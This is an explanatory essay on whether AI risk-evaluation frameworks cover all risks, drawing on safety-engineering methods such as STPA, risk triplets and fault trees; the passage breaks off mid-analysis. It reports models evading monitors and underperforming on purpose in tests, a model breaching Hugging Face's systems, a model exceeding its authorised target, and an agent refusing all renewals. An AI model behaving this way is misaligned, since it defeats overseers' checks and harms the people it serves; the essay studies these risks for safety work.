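# Completeness of risk dimensions in AI evaluation, and models of unacceptable failure

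## What is a risk dimension, and what would make a set of them complete or sufficient?

An AI evaluation framework is a written procedure for deciding what to measure about an AI system, and what to do about the results, before its developer trains it further or releases it. Nobody can test a general-purpose system for everything that might go wrong, so the people who write these frameworks divide the job into risk dimensions. A risk dimension is a kind of harm, a dangerous capability or a behaviour that evaluators assess separately, such as help with biological weapons or skill at breaking into computer networks. Acceptable results on every dimension give the developer good grounds to go ahead only if the list leaves out nothing that matters, which is much harder to show than a good score on any one test.

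OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability of a system to speed up AI research, including research on itself). Each has two thresholds. A model at the High level would significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level would open a new kind of route with no ready precedent, and safeguards must be in place during development. "Severe harm" means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI also studies five "Research Categories": long-range autonomy, sandbagging (behaving differently in a test than in real use), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats.

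OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety testing report released with two new models in November 2026, organises its capability tests by the three tracked categories. OpenAI rated the stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical for cybersecurity and High in the other two, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

Election interference fit naturally under persuasion in the first version of the framework, from 2023, in which OpenAI also tracked cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. It now fits under harmful manipulation in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that the company wrote to meet Californian and European law and that also covers cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI therefore has two different lists in force. The older framework isn't settled either. In August 2026, the company wrote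 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework. Nobody can tell just by reading a list whether it is missing a risk.

### Four kinds of entry

One problem is that the entries are different kinds of thing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on eating disorders and self-harm among teenage users, which are kinds of harm, and on finding unknown security flaws, which is a capability. It also covers whether the model respects restrictions and avoids deceiving its users, which is a behavioural tendency. Other results concern general properties, such as robustness to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) and monitorability (roughly, how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning).

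Robustness failures, capabilities and harms can be stages of the same event. For example, someone who wants a pathogen gets past a model's refusals (a robustness failure), the model gives competent laboratory advice (a capability), and people die (a harm). When one event falls under three entries, it is hard to add the entries up or look for gaps. Someone checking a list of harms can ask who else could suffer and how, and someone checking a list of capabilities can ask what other skills would lead to those harms. Neither question has a clear answer on a mixed list, because an entry of another kind always seems to cover part of the suspected omission. For example, OpenAI's 2025 framework has no separate entry for persuasion, but its description of long-range autonomy includes "successful social engineering attacks". The framework therefore covers, in a way, tricking an employee out of a password,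 but not swaying an election.

The mixture is reasonable as a plan of work. Evaluators need entries that they can test and act on, and OpenAI explains that some research categories cause no direct risk themselves but could weaken the safeguards against other risks. However, this doesn't show that the list is complete. Limiting the list to one kind of entry would not be enough either. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of software systems, criticises attempts to collect every possible harm from machine-learning models, because such collections don't capture how the harms apply to a particular system, how probable they are, or how to find them.

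### Loss, hazard, scenario and risk

Older branches of safety engineering deal with this by distinguishing four ideas. A loss is an outcome that a system's stakeholders regard as unacceptable, stated without its causes (for example, "patients die", with no mention of hackers or software). A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. A scenario is a sequence of events in which something goes wrong, or a class of such sequences. Risk is the set of possible scenarios, together with their likelihoods and consequences.

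Suppose an evaluation tests a model's hacking skills. The loss is that a hospital's records system goes down and patients die. The hazard is that the model can reach computers outside the test environment. This hazard often causes no loss, because the model may never attack anything or the computers it can reach may be well defended, but in the worst case they are poorly defended. In one scenario, the network is badly configured, the model cannot solve its task by legitimate means, and it attacks the hospital's server. Many other scenarios lead to the same loss through this hazard.

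The formal definition of risk comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a paper that grew out of work on nuclear power and similar technologies. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each answer is a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of them:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

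where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it does. (They use "hazard" more loosely than the definition above, for the scenarios and damages without the probabilities. The ocean is the same hazard to a rowboat and to the *Queen Elizabeth*, but the risk of crossing it is very different.)

Two features of this definition matter for AI. First, Kaplan and Garrick describe risk as "probability and consequence" and reject the common formula of probability times consequence. Under that formula, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths equals the certainty of a single death, because both give one expected death, but hardly anyone would treat them as the same problem. Kaplan and Garrick instead plot a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. The analyst draws it by sorting the scenarios by severity and adding up their probabilities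 from the worst one downwards. Second, damage can have several components, such as lives and property, in which case the curve becomes a surface.

The other feature is that each sᵢ is a category. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of every size, each with slightly different damage. Kaplan and Garrick add in a footnote that the categories should be mutually exclusive, so that no event appears twice. A risk dimension such as "cybersecurity" is a very large category, and the categories in the mixed lists described above plainly overlap.

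### Completeness and sufficiency

The 1981 paper treats the table of triplets as the answer if it contains all the scenarios "we can think of". This is a modest standard, and it depends on who lists the scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that someone had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. If asked whether it was risky to reach in, he would have said of course not. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) put more emphasis on completeness, which he marked with a subscript "c" after the closing bracket. He explained that an analyst wants to know "all the possible scenarios, or at least all the important ones".

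A set of risk dimensions is complete if every route to an unacceptable outcome falls under at least one of them. It is sufficient if whatever it omits is too small to change the decision that the set supports. Sufficiency is the weaker standard, and judging it requires knowing what the decision is.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. A developer will release a model only if its chance of contributing, within a year, to an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below 10 in 10,000. Its evaluators list three routes to such an event and overlook a fourth, manipulation. A second developer evaluates the same model with the same list, but counts any event with more than 50 deaths as unacceptable and sets its limit at 50 in 10,000. The two columns are two points on Kaplan and Garrick's curve. The routes are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can be added.

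| Route (chances in 10,000 per year) | At least 1,000 deaths | More than 50 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 4 | 20 |
| Biological or chemical attack | 3 | 10 |
| AI self-improvement | 1 | 1 |
| **Total on the list** | **8** | **31** |
| Manipulation (not on the list) | 0.5 | 30 |
| **True total** | **8.5** | **61** |
| Limit for release | 10 | 50 |

The list is incomplete for both developers. It is still sufficient for the first, since 8 and 8.5 are both under the limit of 10 and the model is released either way. The second developer sees 31 and releases the model, which its own rule would have forbidden had the list been complete. In general, if the listed routes add up to L and the limit is T, an approval is safe from omissions only while the omitted routes add up to less than T − L. That margin is 2 for the first developer and 19 for the second, so the omission leads to a wrong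 release only for the developer with the much larger margin.

An incomplete list is less of a problem for a decision to hold a model back than for a decision to release it. If the listed routes in the first column had added up to 12, the developer would have had reason to hold the model back whatever the list left out, because omitted routes can only add to the total. This is less reassuring when holding back means doing something else that has its own dangers. Kaplan and Garrick told critics of nuclear reactors that whatever people build instead also needs a risk analysis, which will be incomplete in the same way.

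OpenAI uses two severity thresholds. The *Preparedness Framework* sets its threshold at thousands of deaths. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, systemic risks include a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Only the *Frontier Governance Framework* lists manipulation. Leaving it out of the *Preparedness Framework* may be defensible, but the argument would have to be about events on the scale of thousands of deaths, and it would not justify leaving manipulation off a list with the lower threshold.

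The example is easy because the overlooked row has a number in it. A real evaluator who could fill in that row would have put it on the list. Kaplan and Garrick propose an extra "other" entry for everything nobody has listed, but whether anyone can put a sensible probability on it is a hard question. Even known omissions can be hard to estimate. OpenAI says in its governance framework that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, but that it is still at an early stage with manipulation.

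General-purpose systems present a further obstacle. Kaplan advises anyone starting a risk assessment to describe very clearly S₀, the scenario in which everything goes as planned. This is laborious but possible for a power station. It is not obvious what the plan is for a model that will write poems, manage servers and advise on chemistry. Khlaaf argues that a model has too many applications for risk evaluation to be tractable unless the developer states an operating domain, the conditions of use within which it claims the system is safe. A list that suffices for a customer-service assistant may well not suffice for the same model once someone connects it to laboratory equipment.

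### Three kinds of gap

The simplest kind of gap is a missing dimension, where no entry covers a possible route to a loss. Some of these gaps are deliberate, as with persuasion in the 2025 framework. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the whole document applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. He has a point that the framework is biased toward measurable dangers, because OpenAI tracks a category only if it is measurable. A danger that nobody yet knows how to measure can at best become a research category, however large it is.

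A combination of dimensions can also be dangerous when each looks tolerable by itself. Suppose evaluators score two capabilities from 0 to 10 and raise the alarm at 7 on either, while the real danger begins when the product of the two scores passes 30. A model that scores 6 on both raises no alarm, even though the product is 36. OpenAI recognises one such pairing in its table of cybersecurity thresholds, where it warns that hacking skill together with long-range autonomy could let a model get round sandboxing (the isolation of a model's working environment) and monitoring, and so compromise the company's ability to track "all other risks". This interaction is unusually bad because it would make the measurements on every other dimension unreliable.

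Definitions written to avoid overlap can leave gaps of this sort. The same document defines autonomous replication as surviving, spreading and causing severe harm *without* using capabilities that belong to a tracked category. This keeps the categories from overlapping, much as Kaplan and Garrick would want. But read literally, it means that a model that spreads with the help of mediocre hacking could fall under neither category. The model uses a tracked capability, so it doesn't count as autonomous replication, and it may not be good enough at hacking to reach the High threshold.

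Interactions can also occur between systems. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* has a section on unintended communication between agents, so OpenAI has begun to look at this. But testing how one model behaves towards others can't show how a large group of them would behave.

The remaining kind of gap is harder to see because the dimension is on the list but its test is inadequate. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a heading for harmful manipulation, but in place of the table of risk tiers found under the other headings, it has a paragraph in which OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI says that even the mature tests measure proxies, and it treats a single attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. The model may lower that bound further by underperforming on purpose. In tests where evaluators pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, OpenAI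 found that the model could do this without detection. Because the conditions were adversarial, the tests don't show that the model underperforms unprompted, but they do show that it can score below its actual capability without anyone noticing.

Neither definition given earlier covers this kind of gap. A complete list, which is therefore also sufficient, can still lead to the wrong decision if a number on it is wrong.

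An incident from the summer of 2026 shows how easily a missing test can be mistaken for a missing risk dimension. An unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI began rewriting its framework soon afterwards, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The 2025 framework already named cyberattack, autonomy and the bypassing of sandboxes, so the breach did not show that the list lacked a dimension. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for that model, describes one addition made after the breach, a test in which evaluators give a model a difficult or impossible task and see whether it goes beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The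 improvement is large, but OpenAI designed the test with one known incident in mind. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI amended it to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh it alongside the evidence that the model can sometimes tell when it is being tested.

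## How do safety engineers specify unacceptable failure?

Safety engineers build a model of unacceptable failure by first writing down the losses they want to prevent, then the hazards that could lead to those losses, and then the conditions that keep the system out of those hazardous states. A list of dangerous capabilities, by contrast, is hard to check for omissions because it doesn't state what the evaluators want to prevent.

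The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to write a specification of unacceptable failure as part of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of analysing hazards in complex systems. Engineers first list losses, hazards and constraints, and in later steps they look for the causes of each hazard.

### From losses to constraints

Suppose a clinic installs an AI agent to answer patients' messages. The agent reads each message along with the patient's record and writes a reply. It sends prescription renewals to the pharmacy when the clinic's rules allow them, and passes anything it can't handle to a nurse or doctor.

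The stakeholders first name the losses. Leveson and Thomas suggest asking who has a stake in the system and what they value, and then turning each value into a loss. Patients value their health and privacy, and the clinic needs to stay in practice, which gives:

- **L-1:** A patient dies or suffers damage to their health.
- **L-2:** Private medical information reaches someone with no right to it.
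- **L-3:** The clinic loses its authority to prescribe.

None of these mentions AI, software or a mistake by a nurse. Leveson and Thomas warn against naming causes such as "human error" at this stage, because an analyst with one cause in mind easily overlooks the others.

The analysts then decide where the system ends. The most useful boundary includes everything the designers have some control over. At a nuclear plant, engineers can't change the wind or move the nearest city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. The clinic's system includes the agent, the records, the renewal rules and the staff who supervise the agent. Patients, pharmacies and other hospitals are outside it.

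Hazards are states of the system, and the analyst traces each one to at least one loss. The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a safety constraint, and adds a second constraint that specifies what must happen if the first is violated.

| Hazard | Losses | Constraint | If the hazard occurs anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H-1:** An active renewal conflicts with the patient's condition or other medicines, and no clinician has approved it | L-1, L-3 | Every active renewal must be free of conflicts or have a clinician's approval | The clinic must find the conflict and warn the patient before the next dose |
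| **H-2:** A patient who needs a continuing medicine has no valid prescription for it | L-1 | Every such patient must have a valid prescription | The clinic must notice the lapse before the patient runs out |
| **H-3:** A report of urgent symptoms has waited more than 15 minutes without reaching a clinician | L-1 | Every such report must reach a clinician within 15 minutes | The clinic must notice the delay and contact the patient |
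| **H-4:** A patient has advice from the clinic that contradicts accepted treatment | L-1 | All advice must agree with accepted treatment | The clinic must find the error and correct it with the patient |
| **H-5:** Someone without authorisation can read a patient's record | L-2, L-3 | Only authorised people can read a record | The clinic must cut off the access and tell the patient |

A hazard has to be a state that the designers want to prevent, so "aircraft in flight" doesn't qualify, even though every crash starts from that state. "The agent can renew prescriptions" fails for the same reason, because the clinic bought the agent to renew prescriptions. Leveson and Thomas also ban the word "unsafe" from hazard descriptions. "The agent makes an unsafe renewal" doesn't specify which renewals are unsafe, which is what the analyst needs to know.

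Avoiding either of the first two hazards can make the other more likely. An agent that refuses every renewal will never cause H-1, but it will repeatedly cause H-2, and some patients who run out of heart or epilepsy medicine will die. A test that counted every refusal as safe would give this agent a perfect score.

### The unsafe set

The same idea has a mathematical form. Let X be the set of all possible states of the system, and let U be the subset of states in which at least one hazard is present. With five hazards,

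U = U₁ ∪ U₂ ∪ U₃ ∪ U₄ ∪ U₅

where U₁ contains every state in which H-1 is present, and so on. If xₜ is the state at time t, the system is safe when

xₜ ∉ U for every t ≥ 0

whatever its surroundings do. This is a formal version of what Leveson and Thomas mean when they describe hazards as states "we never want the system to get into".

Completeness also becomes easier to state. Let D be the set of states that can lead to an unacceptable loss and that the system doesn't need to enter to do its job. The list of hazards is complete if U contains all of D. This is hard to check because engineers write U themselves, whereas D depends on how the world works, and nobody has a list of its members.

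Even for a small system, an engineer needs to know a lot to apply this definition, starting with which facts belong in the description of a state. For example, a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, might start buying ibuprofen for a sore knee. Taking both raises her risk of serious bleeding. Three yes-or-no facts describe her situation: whether her warfarin renewal is active, whether she takes ibuprofen, and whether a clinician has approved the renewal. They give eight possible states, and only (yes, yes, no) is in U₁.

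Now suppose the designers leave out ibuprofen because the clinic's records only cover prescribed medicines. Of the four states that remain, "renewal active, no approval" now covers two real situations, one hazardous and one harmless. If the designers put this state in U, the agent can never renew warfarin without a clinician's approval. If they leave it out of U, the agent can renew warfarin for a patient at risk of bleeding. They can't solve this by moving the boundary of U, because the two situations differ only in whether the patient takes ibuprofen, which the states no longer record.

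The engineer also has to know how the state can change. The patient can move the system into U by walking into a shop, even if the agent does nothing. To prove that the system never enters U, someone would have to describe everything that patients, pharmacies, staff and the agent might do. The agent is especially hard to describe because, as Khlaaf points out, the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. Engineers therefore can't work out its behaviour from its design the way they might work out a valve's.

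In practice, then, people usually settle for a probability:

P(xₜ ∈ U for some t ≤ T) ≤ ε

where T is the period that the safety claim covers and ε is the largest chance of entering U that anyone will accept. This is a more realistic goal, but it adds two numbers that somebody has to choose.

### Harm from a system that works as specified

Suppose the clinic's specification requires the agent to renew a repeat prescription if the dose is unchanged and a doctor has reviewed it within the past 12 months. The patient asks for her usual warfarin and mentions that she takes ibuprofen every day for her knee. The agent checks the dose and the review date, then sends the renewal. It has followed its specification, but the system is now in state H-1.

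Khlaaf argues that AI researchers overlook cases like this when they equate safety with a system doing what people intend. Engineers call a statement of what stakeholders want a system requirement, and she considers value alignment (designing AI systems so that their goals and behaviour match human values) one kind. Safety requirements are derived separately, by asking what harm the system could do to others, including when it does what its designers intended.

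In her example, the system requirement is that a self-driving car gets into the correct lane for an approaching turn. The safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that swerved in front of a motorcyclist could meet the first requirement but violate the second.

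A defender of alignment could reply that the clinic never intended its patient to bleed, so an agent that understood the clinic's intentions would have asked about the ibuprofen. If "intent" means everything the clinic would want on reflection, this is right, and the disagreement is partly about words. But evaluators can't test an agent against unwritten wishes, and the list of hazards puts the wishes about harm in writing. An organisation can also intend something that is bad for other people, as when a clinic that wants fewer phone calls may be happy with an agent that discourages patients from calling.

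### How severe is too severe?

Engineers need to rank hazards as well as list them. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard usually known as MIL-STD-882E, defines four severity classes. An accident falls into a class if it meets any one of that class's criteria.

| Class | Injury or illness | Environmental damage | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
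| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | At least one lost work day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | No lost work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

H-1 is catastrophic whether one patient dies of bleeding or a thousand do, because the top class has no upper limit. The table therefore can't replace Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve, which distinguishes one death from a thousand.

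The analyst combines the severity class with a probability level to get a risk of High, Serious, Medium or Low. A catastrophic hazard is always at least Medium, even if its probability is "Improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. The risk can be reduced further only by eliminating the hazard, and the standard doesn't count training or warnings as elimination. If the clinic told its nurses to look out for ibuprofen, H-1 might become less likely, but it would still count as a hazard.

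Nuclear regulators have also set limits on the physical state of a plant. In rules dating from the 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission capped the calculated temperature of the metal cladding around reactor fuel at 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) during a loss-of-coolant accident. At very high temperatures, the cladding reacts quickly with steam and turns brittle, and if it breaks, radioactive material can escape from the fuel. The limit gives the unsafe set a precise boundary. Engineers can calculate the temperature for a given accident and compare it with the limit, and laboratory experiments on cladding support setting the limit near that value.

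Little in the clinic example is like this. The 15 minutes in H-3 is a sensible guess about how long an urgent message can wait, and 10 or 20 minutes would have been sensible too.

### How AI work defines unacceptable outcomes

Some AI researchers have adopted the same starting point. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) propose a six-step method for developers to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The first two steps correspond roughly to drawing the boundary and naming the outcomes, and most of the argument comes in the other four.

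In the first step, developers define the decision they want to make and the "macrosystem" it concerns. The macrosystem includes the AI models, the other software and the people involved, such as contractors who review suspicious outputs. The clinic's macrosystem would include the nurses, as the boundary above does.

In the second step, developers replace the vague claim that the system "won't cause a catastrophe" with more concrete ones. For example, Clymer and colleagues suggest claiming that a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) will not leave the server, and that AI systems will not develop weapons of mass destruction. Developers spend the rest of the safety case arguing that these outcomes won't occur, so they won't address any outcome they forgot at this step, however good their arguments are.

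In Leveson and Thomas's terms, both examples are closer to hazards than to losses. Stolen weights don't hurt anyone until somebody uses them. The loss is the catastrophe, which Clymer and colleagues define as devastation of a specified severity, for example thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They suggest its probability over the period of deployment should be below a limit such as 0.1%, and that worse catastrophes should have lower limits. This is the probabilistic formula above, with ε = 0.001 and the catastrophe in place of the hazardous states.

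They also define an AI system as *causing* a catastrophe if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without the direct involvement of the developer's AI systems. Suppose five companies sell models that would all give a terrorist the same help. Whichever model the terrorist uses, the attack would have been likely without it, because the other four were available. Read literally, the definition implies that none of the five companies' systems caused the attack.

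California's Senate Bill 53 mostly avoids this problem. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it was the first in the United States on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Its text, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to either of two outcomes:

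- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
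- evades the control of its developer or user

The law excludes harm from information that is publicly available from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. A company therefore can't defend itself by pointing out that a terrorist could have gotten the same information from a rival's model.

The two thresholds match those in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The definition matters because large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They can include dangers outside the definition, but the law doesn't require it.

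The definition leaves out some serious dangers because it requires both a listed outcome and a listed route to it. The July 2025 committee version of the bill included conducting *or assisting in* a cyberattack among the routes, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The enacted version covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network and 60 patients die, the loss is above the threshold, but the route doesn't seem to be on the list. A definition based only on the two outcomes would have included this case.

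### Why start from outcomes?

The main advantage of starting from outcomes is that many causes lead to few outcomes. H-1 could arise because the agent misreads a message, the record is out of date, two patients have the same name, a patient slips the agent a hidden instruction, or a tired nurse clicks "approve". An analyst who started from faults would have to list all of these and could not know when the list was complete. H-1 covers them in one line, along with causes nobody has thought of yet. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards at this level, partly because it is harder to see what is missing from a long list.

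A list of faults also leaves out accidents in which nothing is broken. Leveson and Thomas's example is "controlled flight into terrain", in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. The warfarin renewal was similar.

A short list with links between its levels is easy to check. In *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, slides for a training workshop, Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026) analyze a software service like those Google runs. They list four losses (revenue, brand trust, legal compliance, and injury or loss of life) and four hazards, such as the service being unreachable or delivering inaccurate data. They then mark which losses each hazard can lead to. None of the hazards is linked to injury or loss of life. Either the service can't hurt anyone and the loss doesn't belong on the list, or a hazard or a link is missing. This is only a teaching example, but a reader can spot the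 discrepancy in under a minute, and it would be much harder to find in a list of 300 software faults.

In the same slides, the trainers consider an engineer who needlessly returns the service to an earlier version. None of the four hazards fits, so they suggest adding a fifth: the service can't keep to its release schedule. Leveson and Thomas expect this kind of revision.

However, some of the brevity comes from postponing work. "A patient comes to harm" would cover every medical hazard in the clinic, but it would be useless because it gives the engineers nothing to build or test. More specific hazards are more useful, but a list of them is more likely to miss something. Working from outcomes lets people check the top level of the model properly, but they still have to look for the causes underneath, which are open-ended.

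### Who chooses the losses?

The method can't correct a bad choice of losses. Leveson and Thomas say that a loss can be anything unacceptable to any stakeholder, but also that management, regulators or customers may decide which losses the analysis will cover. The clinic's list above covers only harm to patients and the clinic. If the agent renews opioids for a grandparent who no longer needs them, and a teenage grandson takes them and dies, his death isn't a loss on the list because he isn't a patient.

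The 2012 edition of the military standard, for example, already told analysts to consider effects on the public, but its statement of purpose named the protection of personnel, defence systems, property and the environment. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reports that the Department added the reduction of civilian harm in September 2023. The new definition of civilian harm covers deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property in military operations. Analysts must also consider, where practicable, the essential services that civilians depend on. The change came from an action plan that the Secretary of Defense had approved the year before. Engineers already knew that weapons can kill civilians, but the standard changed when someone with authority decided that this type of harm belonged in it.

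AI developers have the same problem more severely, because they write their own lists and many of the possible losses fall on other people. The Google example lists loss of revenue first and loss of life last. That order may mean nothing, but a company might well protect its revenue if the two conflicted. Clymer and colleagues have developers specify the unacceptable outcomes and a separate evaluator, such as a regulator, assess the result. This helps only if the evaluator can reject the list of outcomes as well as the evidence about them.

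Legislation gives more people a say in which failures are unacceptable, but interests still influence the decision. California's lawmakers narrowed SB 53 in several ways to meet opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* analysis (September 2025). One change excluded falls in the value of shares from the $1 billion of damage. This was a decision about whose losses count, although there is a reasonable case for it, since a company's shares can lose $1 billion in value on a rumour.

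Leveson and Thomas advise writing down any losses that the analysis deliberately excludes, which is probably the best low-effort remedy. The clinic could still leave out the teenager, but it would have to record that it had done so.

### Gradual harm and arbitrary thresholds

The unsafe set suits events with a clear before and after, but some harms develop gradually. In the first month, the clinic's nurses read every message that the agent handles. The agent is nearly always right, so they begin to skim, and by the second year they approve its decisions without looking. A nurse would now miss an emergency that she would once have caught, even though the system didn't enter a bad state on any particular day.

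Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, find the same division in writing about loss of control over AI. Some authors fear a sudden takeover, while others fear that people will gradually stop exercising meaningful oversight, or that society will come to depend on AI systems until it can no longer direct them. Authors also disagree about whether loss of control is a hazard or a loss. Most treat it as a hazard, meaning a dangerous state that may lead to harm. Barrett and colleagues contrast this with a view they attribute to Francesca Gomez, that losing control is a harm in itself. If loss of control is only a hazard, a developer can argue that a particular instance is tolerable because no harm will follow from it, but that argument isn't available if loss of control is itself a loss.

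The formal definition can cover gradual harm, because a state can include a record of the past. The clinic could slip made-up emergencies into the nurses' queue every month, measure the share that they catch, and put every state with a share below 95% into U. But this works only if somebody thinks to measure the nurses' attention before it has gone. Otherwise their attention is a missing fact, like the ibuprofen. For a whole society's dependence on AI, it isn't clear what anyone should measure, or who could restore the earlier state once the measurement had crossed the threshold.

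SB 53 covered less gradual harm by the time it was enacted. In July 2025 the definition included harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the enacted version includes only harm from a single incident. If the same agent worked in a thousand clinics and 60 patients bled to death one at a time over a year, the deaths would not count together, even if the agent's behaviour were on the list of routes.

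Thresholds such as 95% or 50 people seem somewhat arbitrary. The bill's threshold fell from more than 100 people in July to more than 50 by September, while its financial threshold stayed at $1 billion. The change probably didn't reflect any new finding about where catastrophe begins. The military standard's financial limits also changed, rising in the 2012 edition. Labels vary too. One U.S. Air Force test complex classes as "low" the risks that the standard classes as "medium", so an improbable fatal accident counts as a low risk there, although it never can under the standard itself. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that a working group reviewing the standard had found 62 gaps in it.

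A threshold can be useful even if it is partly arbitrary. A speed limit of 30 miles per hour is partly arbitrary, but it is much better than asking drivers not to go too fast. A published threshold stops a developer from deciding after the test that the result was acceptable. Arbitrariness is a problem only when a decision depends on the threshold's exact value, which evaluators can check by varying it. If a model passes at 100 deaths and fails at 50, they should examine the model much more closely before relying on either number.

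## How do hazard analysis techniques generate their lists?

After engineers name the hazards, they use a hazard analysis to find out what could cause them. An analyst draws a model of the system and then asks the same few questions about every item in it. The items are parts, events, functions or commands, depending on the technique. The analyst can fairly call the finished list exhaustive, but only relative to the model, because the procedure doesn't examine anything the analyst left out.

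The clinic's messaging agent shows how much the choice of items matters. Its five hazards were a conflicting renewal that no clinician has approved (H-1), a lapsed prescription (H-2), an urgent report left waiting too long (H-3), wrong advice (H-4) and a record that the wrong people can read (H-5). The patient who takes warfarin and ibuprofen is a good test of each technique because the agent followed its rules when it renewed her warfarin, and nothing in the clinic broke.

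### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the parts of a system and asks how each one could fail, why, and with what effect. A failure mode is a way a part can fail, such as a valve sticking open or closed. Many engineers also rate how critical each failure is, based on its severity and probability. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, traces the method to a 1949 procedure for weapons systems and notes that NASA later used it on the Apollo programme.

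A few rows for the clinic might look like this:

| Part | Failure mode | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the patient records | Returns an old copy | The nightly update stops | The agent misses a new medicine (H-1) |
| Connection to the pharmacy | Drops a renewal | Network fault | The patient runs out of medicine (H-2) |
| Nurses' alarm | Stays silent | Flat battery | An urgent report waits (H-3) |
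| Language model inside the agent | Misreads a message | Unclear | Anything from H-1 to H-5 |

The first three rows are useful because each points to something an engineer can fix or monitor. The last row is too broad to be useful. An alarm can fail in only a few ways, but a language model can misread a message in countless ways, and an engineer can't work out what to fix or monitor from a single row that covers them all.

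FMEA enumerates the failure modes of each listed part, one at a time. If the clinic's system has 50 parts with three failure modes each, the complete table has 150 rows. The table leaves out every accident that requires two failures at once. Covering pairs of failures in different parts would add 11,025 rows, so analysts rarely try.

The warfarin patient isn't in the table either, and adding pairs wouldn't help, because no part failed. Thomas illustrates the general problem with two overlapping circles, one for scenarios that involve a failure and one for unsafe scenarios. FMEA covers only part of the failure circle, so analysts spend time on some failures that could never hurt anyone and miss the unsafe scenarios in which everything works as specified.

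### Fault tree analysis

In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts with one unacceptable event and works back to the combinations of smaller events that could produce it. In the tree, an AND gate means all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. Bell Laboratories developed the method in 1961 to study how a Minuteman missile might launch by accident.

Suppose the clinic adds a drug-interaction checker, a conventional program that blocks any renewal that conflicts with a medicine in the patient's record. A small tree for H-1 would be:

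- **Top event:** a conflicting renewal goes out without a clinician's approval. This needs all three of the following (AND):
  - **A:** the patient takes a conflicting medicine
  - The agent misses the conflict, because of either of these (OR):
    - **R:** the record omits the medicine
    - **B:** the agent overlooks the medicine in the record
  - The checker misses the conflict, because of either of these (OR):
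    - **R:** the record omits the medicine
    - **C:** the checker's database lacks this interaction

The main output is a list of minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the top event. Writing AND as multiplication and OR as addition,

A(R + B)(R + C) = AR + ABC

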